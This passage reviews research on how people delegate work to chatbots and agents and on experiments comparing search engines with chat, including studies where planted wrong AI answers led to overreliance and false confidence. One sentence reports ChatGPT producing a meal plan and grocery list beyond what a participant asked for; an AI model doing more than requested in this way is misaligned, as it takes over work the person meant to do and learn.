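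OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) gives more detailed data, matching requests to 165 work activities from a US government database of occupations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions was the most common activity in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests. Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. These labels describe the kind of work a request resembles, so "making decisions" could include a manager who asks for the arguments on each side as well as one who hands over the decision by asking for a verdict.

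### How Anthropic measures automation

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorts whole conversations by how the person and the chatbot divide the work, and publishes the results in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. *Learning curves*, the March report (Anthropic, 2026), divides five types of interaction into two groups: automation, in which Claude completes a task with little input from the person, and augmentation, in which the two work on it together or the person learns something.

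| Type | Group | What the florist might do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Ask for a letter to a dealer and take the first version |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Ask for the letter, then tell Claude to make it shorter |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Work out a delivery plan with Claude over several drafts |
| Validation | Augmentation | Write the plan herself and ask Claude to find mistakes |
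| Learning | Augmentation | Ask how payload differs from towing weight |

A feedback loop is hard to tell apart from task iteration because the florist reacts to a draft in both. They differ in how much she contributes, which a language model has to estimate from the text.

The shares have gone up and down. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) compares three samples from Claude's consumer website and apps. The August figures for the two groups are calculated from the changes it reports between August and November. A few conversations fit neither group.

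| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation led only in the report that Anthropic (2025) published in September 2025. At the time, the rise in directive conversations seemed to show that people were increasingly delegating entire tasks. By January 2026, Anthropic had concluded that the August figures overstated the speed of the change, but that the underlying trend was still towards automation, whose share had risen from 41% to 45%.

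Three samples, each covering seven days, are limited evidence for that conclusion. Augmentation increased slightly again in the February 2026 data. Automation on the consumer product seems to have been a little higher in late 2025 than at the start of the year, without rising steadily in between.

People worked with Claude more collaboratively in the autumn. Most of the increase came from people revising work with Claude rather than asking it for explanations. It happened across many kinds of work, so a change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain it. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged it.

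Better models can also change these shares even if people hand over the same tasks. A conversation is directive if Claude writes the florist a good letter the first time, but becomes a feedback loop if the florist asks for a shorter one. Subtracting the directive share from the automation share leaves about 14% for feedback loops in January 2025, 10% in August and 13% in November. Some of the August rise in directive conversations may therefore have come from people who no longer needed to send a draft back.

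More back-and-forth doesn't always mean that the person makes more of the choices. Anthropic rated how much autonomy users gave Claude, and this rose between November 2025 and February 2026 even though augmentation rose too. A florist could exchange ten messages with Claude about the color of her new website while leaving its structure, wording and payment system to Claude. The conversation would count as augmentation even though she had delegated most of the decisions.

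### Do experienced users delegate less?

Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate on their work, and much less likely to give a directive and leave Claude to it. In 2025, Anthropic had suggested that automated use might be more typical of experienced users. The longer-term users were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work.

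Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points before any adjustment. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow type of task, such as financial analysis of a particular company. After further adjustments for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation, it was about 4 points. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so an answer that looked right but contained an error could have been counted as a success.

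There are several possible explanations:

- **Learning.** People may find out through practice that they get better results by reacting to drafts and adding information. The difference in success fits this, since it remains when the tasks are similar.
- **Early adopters.** People who joined early may always have worked this way. Many were programmers or had other technical jobs, and the tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts. Newer users were more likely to want a haiku or a sports score, which takes one message.
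- **Dropouts.** Anthropic's data include only people who still use Claude. Suppose that half of those who joined a year ago wanted finished work from a single prompt, were disappointed and left. The remaining users would iterate more on average even if none of them had changed.
- **A move to other products.** Experienced users may send the jobs they want to hand over completely to a coding agent, and keep the chatbot for work they want to discuss.

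The adjustments make it less likely that easier tasks alone explain experienced users' success. They can't show how the people who left had worked, or whether any one person changed. The sign-up date measures only experience with Claude, so someone who joined last week may have used ChatGPT for three years.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed little, which gives some support to the early-adopter explanation. However, people could learn to delegate differently without writing longer sentences. To separate learning from the other explanations, researchers would need to follow people from their first conversation, include those who stop using the product, and count their use of other products.

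In a later 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage and found that people with a higher share of automated sessions thought AI could already do more of their work. They may have come to believe this by handing over whole tasks and seeing the results, or they may have handed over the tasks because they already believed it. The heaviest delegators reported learning as much as everyone else, but people are not always good judges of their own learning. Women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after accounting for occupation, but women made up only 12% of the sample.

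### Work that has moved from chat to agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as opening files, running programs and correcting its errors. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming, and Anthropic's Cowork is an agent for other computer work. When people move tasks from a chatbot to an agent, some of the clearest cases of delegation no longer appear in the chat records.

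OpenAI says its consumer data probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they exclude Codex and the accounts that companies provide for their staff. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that the data also exclude its education products. The fall in programming, maths and data analysis from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests may therefore be partly a move to Codex. A programmer who stopped pasting code into ChatGPT and started giving Codex whole features to build would appear in the consumer data to be delegating less.

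Anthropic saw this kind of move in its February 2026 sample, where coding was shifting from the chatbot to the company's API. Developers use the API to connect Claude to other software, including Claude Code. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so the share of calls is no longer the share of jobs that people handed over.

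For a more useful comparison in the later 2026 report, Anthropic had a language model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each session, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and grouped the sessions by what they produced. These ratings come close to measuring delegation because they cover the choices made along the way. Translations and calculations scored lowest, since the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations scored highest.

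For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, which Anthropic counted together. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of that arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they delegate more when making the same thing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

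A better model explains only part of the difference. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, far more often, but the difference was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the smaller Sonnet. The users may also differ, since someone who writes blog posts with a programming tool is probably a confident user. And a single prompt can contain a long and careful brief. The comparison doesn't show that the same florist would go from 13 messages to one if she switched products.

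When people hand over larger jobs, they sometimes do more themselves as well. In chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn.

Researchers hand over some tasks much more than others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. The scientists it surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing it. Researchers may be keeping more of the work they consider most important, or data analysis may simply be what the tools do best.

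Anthropic's own staff are an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A count of chat messages would therefore miss most of what these employees delegate. The ratio doesn't mean that agents do six times as much useful work, because one person can run several agents at once, and an agent can spend an hour on something a person would have skipped.

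Personal agents with access to someone's accounts can take on everyday errands by browsing the web, sending messages and paying for things. Shopping is still a small part of what people discuss with ChatGPT. *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026) also reports that most of ChatGPT's responses named no brand. A florist who asks ChatGPT which van to buy shows purchase intent, but she still has to call the dealer, negotiate and pay. A personal agent could take over some of those steps. To find out how often people let agents do this, researchers would need to count the purchases and messages that agents complete, and how many of them the person approved first. Counting the people who have set up an agent wouldn't be enough, because some will use it only to look things up.

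## Experiments that compare search with chat

Usage records can't separate the effect of a chatbot from differences in who uses it and what they need it for. Researchers can do so by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning each person a tool. The groups then differ only by chance in what they need, what they already know and how hard they try.

This control has drawbacks. Participants receive a question that someone else has worked out, so they skip much of the difficulty Taylor described of turning a vague dissatisfaction into a clear request. They usually have to stay with one tool, and often face no consequences for a wrong answer.

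### Choosing a delivery vehicle

The florist's search for a van resembles a task that four Microsoft researchers set in spring 2023. For *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. The later, published version is *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025).

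In each of five tasks, participants chose which of two SUVs would make the better delivery vehicle. The correct choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length when the seats were folded down, because a delivery vehicle should hold many packages and still be easy to park.

One group used a search engine built on Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The other used an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It answered in sentences and showed its calculations, but gave no sources and had no memory of earlier messages. The researchers left out memory so that any difference would come from the kind of answer and not from having a conversation.

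The researchers scored the complexity of each request from 1 to 5, with one point for each vehicle, one for each of the two measurements and one for the calculation. "Jeep Wrangler length" scores 2, and a question asking which of two named SUVs has the higher ratio of cargo space to length scores 5.

| Average result | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
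| Requests per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of requests (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The usage records could not provide this evidence of a difference in complexity. Everyone had the same need, yet people put almost twice as much of it into each request when they were writing to an AI. The gap widened with practice, as requests to the AI tool became more complex over the five tasks and search queries became simpler.

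But the full question was on the screen, where people could copy it, and each group had received a short tutorial on its tool. The scale measures how much of a given question people passed on to the tool, not whether they would have mentioned a low garage door if the question hadn't. The result is better evidence for the prediction about delegation, because people who asked for the ratio handed over the comparison and the arithmetic as well as the search for facts.

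Each task involved four measurements, but the search group needed less effort than one might expect because many people found a web page that already compared the two vehicles. Such pages often exist for popular products, which reduces the advantage of an AI that can make the comparison on request.

### How one wrong figure misled half the group

The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers had chosen it because GPT-3.5 tended to give this SUV's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. The roomier vehicle then appeared to have the smaller space. Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 24 chose correctly, and the result depended on what they had typed:

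- **One request (30 people).** Twenty-three received a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle. Most of them had pasted in the question from the instructions. The other seven received a correct answer and chose correctly, and they had mostly put the question in their own words.
- **Two requests (10 people).** Six received correct answers and chose correctly, while four received wrong answers and chose wrongly.
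- **Four or more requests (11 people).** All of them received correct answers and chose correctly.

Every participant's choice therefore matched what the tool had told them. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was strangely small for such a large SUV.

The researchers had configured the tool to give the same response to identical text. People who pasted in the same wording therefore got the same mistake, so the 23 failures are closer to one error repeated than to 23 separate ones. The 47% also depends on which vehicle the researchers chose. It shows what people did when the AI was wrong, but doesn't measure how often a chatbot misleads shoppers.

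People chose their own wording, so the ones who rephrased the question may also have been more careful. Yet the wording itself clearly mattered, because it determined which answer the tool gave. Most people would probably have avoided the error by asking for the measurements separately. Pasting in a whole assignment may be a common shortcut. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (Guan and Wang, 2025) studied only five students, two of whom started by copying the entire task into Microsoft's Copilot.

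The mistake fits the definition of overreliance because participants could have checked the result with a second, simpler request. Those who used the AI tool rated its results as reliable as the search group rated theirs, which suggests that most of those who were misled did not notice.

Another possible explanation is that some participants thought their job was to report what the tool said. They earned $4 whether or not they chose correctly, which makes this more plausible. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that random assignment should have spread such misunderstandings evenly across the groups, but they would still lead to more wrong choices in the group whose tool gave a wrong answer. Part of the gap between 93% and 47% could therefore come from people who were following the instructions as they understood them.

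### Marking doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check an AI tool's answers. All 120 participants used the same tool, this time for three tasks, and it was likely to make an error in the last one. The tool ran on the older GPT-3 because the researchers needed the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced, which GPT-3.5 did not provide.

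One group saw plain text. A second saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third also saw the more probable figures in green. On the last task, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group with only red marks and 58% of the group with both colors.

The marks worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants whose first request covered the whole comparison, the researchers counted how many asked a meaningful follow-up question:

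| Group | When the answer was right (task 2) | When the answer was wrong (task 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Colored marks | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People who saw no marks were no more likely to follow up on a wrong answer than on a right one, but people who saw marks followed up more than twice as often when the answer was wrong. They weren't simply more suspicious of every answer, which would have taken extra time on the correct ones too. More than 40% of the people who saw marks still chose the wrong vehicle.

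The experiment's conditions favored the marks. The researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first request in the last task, so an error was likely to come with low confidence, and anyone who asked again could get the right figure. Outside the laboratory, a model can assign a high probability to a false figure and repeat the mistake when asked again. The experiment shows that people respond to a warning in the right place, but not how to produce such warnings in ordinary use.

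### Whether newer chatbots change the result

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now old models, and the tools in these experiments could not search the web. A current chatbot could look up the 4Runner's dimensions and link to the manufacturer. The 47% figure therefore no longer shows how well people do with AI, although people may still accept a single answer as readily as they did then.

Later experiments with chatbots that could search found less difference in accuracy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) summarize several of them in *The Decision to Verify*. Liang and colleagues had people use both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. Participants did equally well with each, but with the chatbot they clicked less, spent less time and felt more successful. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several options using ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites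 and performed no worse.

In these two experiments, visiting fewer sites saved people effort. But Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people who relied mainly on chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some of them trusted an answer because it "sounded reasonable". People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, even if the chatbot provides links.

Chatbots aren't always faster than search, either. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to choose an event to attend from about 4,000 listings on the ticket-selling site Ticketmaster. One group had drop-down menus for the date and type of event and a search box that matched exact words. Another had only a chatbot that recommended events from the same listings, and a third had both.

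Allu and Kagan measured how much people valued the event they had picked by having them choose between a ticket and various amounts of cash, up to $50. One participant in 20 then received the ticket or the money according to one of those choices, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

| Average result | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
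| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

The chatbot group took the longest and liked its choices the least. In dollars, though, only the difference between the chatbot group and the group with both tools was statistically significant. The study compared the chatbot with menus for a single catalog, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would do worse than a search of the whole web.

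The kind of task may explain why chat was faster for SUVs and slower for events. Participants in the SUV experiment received an exact criterion that they could paste in. Choosing an event means working out what one would enjoy. People browsing without a particular event in mind did worse with the chatbot than with search, while those looking for a specific artist, venue or team did just as well with it.

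Allu and Kagan's logs suggest that people had two difficulties. Faced with an empty chat box, they had to guess what the catalog contained, so they often asked for kinds of events it did not have or searched too narrowly. They also put their effort into writing prompts and then picked something near the top of the list. Belkin and colleagues had hoped that dialogue would help people who could not specify what they lacked. In this experiment, a menu of what was available helped them more than a chatbot they had to prompt.

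Chat results were similar for GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, and the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The same separate system chose the events in every case, and the three models only wrote the accompanying reply, so the results don't rule out that better models help people search. A stronger model that ran its own searches, or asked people what they had enjoyed before, might well have made a difference.

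### Effort and the quality of reasoning

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, tested whether people can reach the right answer quickly and still learn little. In April and May 2023, they asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend on whether sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles was a health risk. The students had exactly 20 minutes to research the question, 47 of them with Google and 44 with ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. They then wrote a recommendation with reasons, without looking at any pages, notes or conversations.

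Before they wrote it, the students rated their mental effort on three scales from 1 to 7. Cognitive load theory, which explains how the limits of working memory affect learning, separates three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, and extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, such as sorting through irrelevant pages. Germane load is the effort of connecting ideas and building understanding, which is useful according to the theory.

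Two raters then counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the risk that people could inhale particles from sprays. The last column gives the effect size, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with the choice of tool.

| Measure | Google | ChatGPT | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load | 3.96 | 3.00 | 0.09 |
| Intrinsic load | 4.43 | 3.16 | 0.15 |
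| Germane load | 4.79 | 3.14 | 0.27 |
| Relevant points mentioned | 1.87 | 1.20 | 0.11 |

ChatGPT made the work easier in every respect, and its users gave fewer reasons. These effects are medium to large by the usual standards of psychology. The difference in reasons was about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point list, and neither group did well.

The score counts relevant points, which is only part of good reasoning. A student who listed three points without weighing them would score higher than one who explained a single decisive fact. Students could also reach either conclusion, since the list included both the point that risks are low and the point that they are high or uncertain.

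ChatGPT users gave advice about as varied as Google users did, although Stadler and colleagues had expected it to be more uniform. In the ChatGPT group, 28 students recommended the sunscreen, 9 advised against it and 7 were neutral. In the Google group, 24 recommended it, 15 advised against it and 8 were neutral. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

In a further analysis, the difference in germane load statistically accounted for the difference in reasons, as it would if ChatGPT users had thought less about how the facts fit together. That interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the effort, and something else might have affected both effort and reasons. The questionnaire is also ambiguous. The paper's sample question about germane load asks whether it was difficult to connect the central content,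 and a student could agree because the task was confusing.

The fixed 20 minutes also makes the result harder to interpret, because some ChatGPT users may have had a satisfactory answer after five and spent the rest waiting. They might have learned as much per minute of work as the Google users, or more, but the experiment did not record when they stopped working.

### Depth of learning with the same facts

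Students who use Google may read different information from those who use ChatGPT, so a difference in the advice they give could come from the content. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing researchers, tried to separate content from format in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. Their abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), proposes that people develop shallower knowledge from an AI summary than from web links, even when the core facts are the same, because a summary leaves them less to discover and combine for themselves.

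In a typical experiment by Melumad and Yun, people researched a topic with ChatGPT or Google and then wrote advice for a friend. In some versions, the researchers gave both groups identical facts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. They assessed depth using participants' reports about their own learning, human judges' ratings and text-analysis software. People who had learned from AI summaries wrote less informative advice and felt less invested in it.

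Melumad and Yun showed the advice to 1,501 evaluators who did not know which tool the writer had used. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the evaluators rated advice based on AI searches as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it.

The versions with identical facts are the most useful part of this work because they rule out the possibility that ChatGPT simply gave worse information. They support White's earlier argument, based on how the systems work, that people learn something from finding and combining sources. But with more than 10,000 participants, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is better established than its practical importance.

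Advice is also an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone may understand a topic but write two dull sentences about it because they feel little attachment to what they found. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. They had less reason to think about what they read than a florist who is about to spend £15,000 of her own money.

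### Eight days with one tool

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but in *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. Each morning they received a topic, such as how to eat well while traveling, and spent at least ten minutes researching it with either ChatGPT or Google. They wrote a diary entry about how they had done the research and took a knowledge test at the end. To keep AI summaries out of the Google group's results, the researchers asked that group to add "-ai" to every query.

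The diaries show people's habits in more detail than test scores can. Mittal and colleagues analyzed 98 entries from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group.

| Behavior described in the diary | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Judged information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checked against another source | 3% | 19% |
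| Took away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Took away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient to eat and gave their height, weight and activity level. A Google user searched for the amounts recommended for a balanced meal. This supports the prediction that people tell a chatbot more about themselves, and these participants had not been given a question to paste in. One drawback, which was not part of the prediction, is that a person who gets a tailored answer may never see the general rule behind it.

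ChatGPT sometimes gave people more than they had requested. The researchers had asked participants to learn how to plan meals, but when one participant asked about nutrients for a balanced meal, ChatGPT wrote a meal plan and then offered a grocery list. The same participant intended to let ChatGPT write the plans after the study ended.

The gap in checking is in the direction of the third prediction, but the diaries record only what people chose to write down. A Google user who compares three websites has done something they can describe, while a ChatGPT user who silently compares an answer with what they already know may not think to mention it. Mittal and colleagues caution against treating the counts as measurements. Each participant also wrote several entries, so the entries came from few people.

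Many participants dropped out or were removed for poor diary entries, so only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished. This weakens the main advantage of random assignment, because those who stayed may differ between the groups in patience or interest.

The Google group scored higher on the final test, averaging 12.86 points against 11.62, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in such small groups. The gaps were larger on two questions. After the eight days, 95% of Google users and 57% of ChatGPT users could interpret a nutrition label, though the two groups had done about equally well on that question at the start. Several ChatGPT users had complained that they saw no real labels. On the other question, a comparison of animal and plant protein, 57% of Google users and 21% of ChatGPT users answered correctly.

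The researchers tested many questions separately, so one or two such gaps could be due to chance. The label result, at least, may have little to do with mental effort, because people searching the web come across pictures of labels, which a text description doesn't include. A chatbot that showed real labels might close much of that gap.

### Brain activity while writing essays

In a four-month study of 54 people, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) compared writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine and with no tool. They recorded participants' brain activity using EEG, which measures electrical signals through sensors on the scalp. According to hellogreg's blog post *LLMs reduce creative cognition and prevent learning*, the ChatGPT group did worse than both other groups on neural, linguistic and behavioral measures.

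The search group matters because it also used a computer and outside information. If the ChatGPT group differed only from the group with no tool, the cause might be having help of any kind. But an essay is an unusual task for comparing search with chat, because ChatGPT can write the essay while a search engine can only provide material for it. Lower brain activity in the ChatGPT group may therefore mean that people did less of the writing, which would be little evidence of how they look for information.

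The study divided 54 people among three conditions, an average of 18 per group, which is too few to estimate the size of the differences reliably. The blog post's description of AI users as having "basically disabled parts of their brain" goes far beyond the data. Weaker EEG signals during a task may show that someone is less engaged in it, but they are not evidence of damage. A person using a calculator for long division would presumably show less activity too.

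### People who can use both tools

Stadler and colleagues excluded one student for using both ChatGPT and a search engine, but many people use both when unsupervised. In Iannelli and Ai's browsing panel, most sessions with a chatbot included other web activity. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people who adopted chatbots increasingly combined them with search and visited a wider range of websites.

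This seems to conflict with the diaries, in which ChatGPT users browsed much less. Both results can be true because Mittal and colleagues required participants to use their assigned tool for the daily task, while Gholami and colleagues observed people who could visit any site they liked. People who adopted chatbots may also have been growing more active online for other reasons. Still, experiments that allow only one tool probably exaggerate how much chatbot use reduces comparing and checking.

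People who have both tools may not use each for what it does best. Allu and Kagan's participants did no better, but also not measurably worse, with menus and a chatbot together than with menus alone. In Guan and Wang's small study, students using Bing grouped and labeled what they found, but with Copilot they mostly highlighted parts of the answer and left out the rest. A florist who asks a chatbot for a shortlist of vans and then searches for each one by name may never find out about a van the chatbot left out.

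## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

In the SUV experiment, one wrong figure on one question misled about half of the people using the AI tool. Other researchers have controlled when the AI errs, so they can compare how people answer when the AI is right, when it is wrong and when they have no AI.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bouquet and a vase might cost £11 together, with the bouquet costing £10 more than the vase. Many people first think the vase costs £1, but then the bouquet would cost £11 and the pair £12. The right answer is 50p.

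Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at such puzzles. For most puzzles, people could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no AI.

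| Result | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the advice after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Accuracy was 25 points higher with correct advice than with no AI, and roughly 15 points lower with wrong advice. These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chat had no effect when people didn't open it, its effect when they did was about twice as large.

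The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence than the 79.8%, because it accounts for the mistakes people make without help. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and the group with no AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who would have written "£1" anyway is still counted in the 79.8% as having followed the advice.

People with access to the AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because they answered about 51% of the puzzles correctly, averaged over right and wrong advice, which was around five points more than the other group. But their confidence was 12 points higher, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong advice.

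People who said they trusted AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them more accurate.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people attempted the puzzles with either no time limit or 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the AI on all but one randomly placed puzzle, where the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Part of the drop came from people running out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted missing answers as wrong.

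The deadline didn't make people open the chat more often. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy under the deadline was 71.3% when the advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People with a deadline and a correct chatbot did much better than people with neither a deadline nor a chatbot, although those who chose to use the chat may have differed from the others.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether better reasons to be accurate would make people more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right.

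| Correct answers | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles with right advice | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles with wrong advice | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| All puzzles with AI | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Among people who opened the chat, pay and feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

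Even so, the AI gave these people no overall benefit. They got 63.3% of the puzzles right with it and 64.2% without it (last column). Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 for people who had no pay or feedback, probably because people who were trying harder had more correct answers to lose. The figures without AI come from only one puzzle per person, so these differences are approximate.

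Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Feedback after every answer is also rare outside a laboratory; a florist who buys the wrong van, for example, may not find out for weeks.

### Surrender or offloading?

Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with cognitive offloading, by which they mean getting help from the AI while still thinking about the problem.

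To measure surrender and offloading, the researchers looked at the puzzles on which people opened the chat and received a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected it and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

These labels are based on what people answered, but the distinction is about how they thought. Someone who worked through the vase puzzle, arrived at £1 and then saw that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered, even though they had thought about it. Someone who remembered the puzzle from school and ignored the chatbot's answer would count as having offloaded, though the chatbot had done none of their thinking. When the advice is right, people who check it usually give the same answer as people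 who don't, so this method cannot tell them apart.

The 73.2% is therefore an upper limit on surrender in these cases. To measure surrender directly, researchers would need evidence of people's thinking, such as their own answers before they see the AI's, or a record of what they do while deciding. The results are better evidence of overreliance, which doesn't depend on what people were thinking. People could have checked the AI's answer in a few seconds by adding £1 and £11.

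### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's experiments measured only whether people were right or wrong. But a person who doesn't know something can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to decline.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Each person was asked six questions and could decline any of them. The table gives the share of questions declined.

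| Experiment | Money at stake | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: saved AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

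In the last experiment, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it, as they do with AI summaries in search, and the effect was about as large.

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, including lucky guesses.

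When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, people with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined 8%, so they got about 76% wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

The stakes made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were correct. Money had a similar and fairly small effect on people's willingness to decline with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect.

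These results fit the definition of overreliance less well than the puzzles do. People can't work out the color of a turtle by thinking harder, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked it up. But people could always decline, and they had much less reason to be confident than they thought.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

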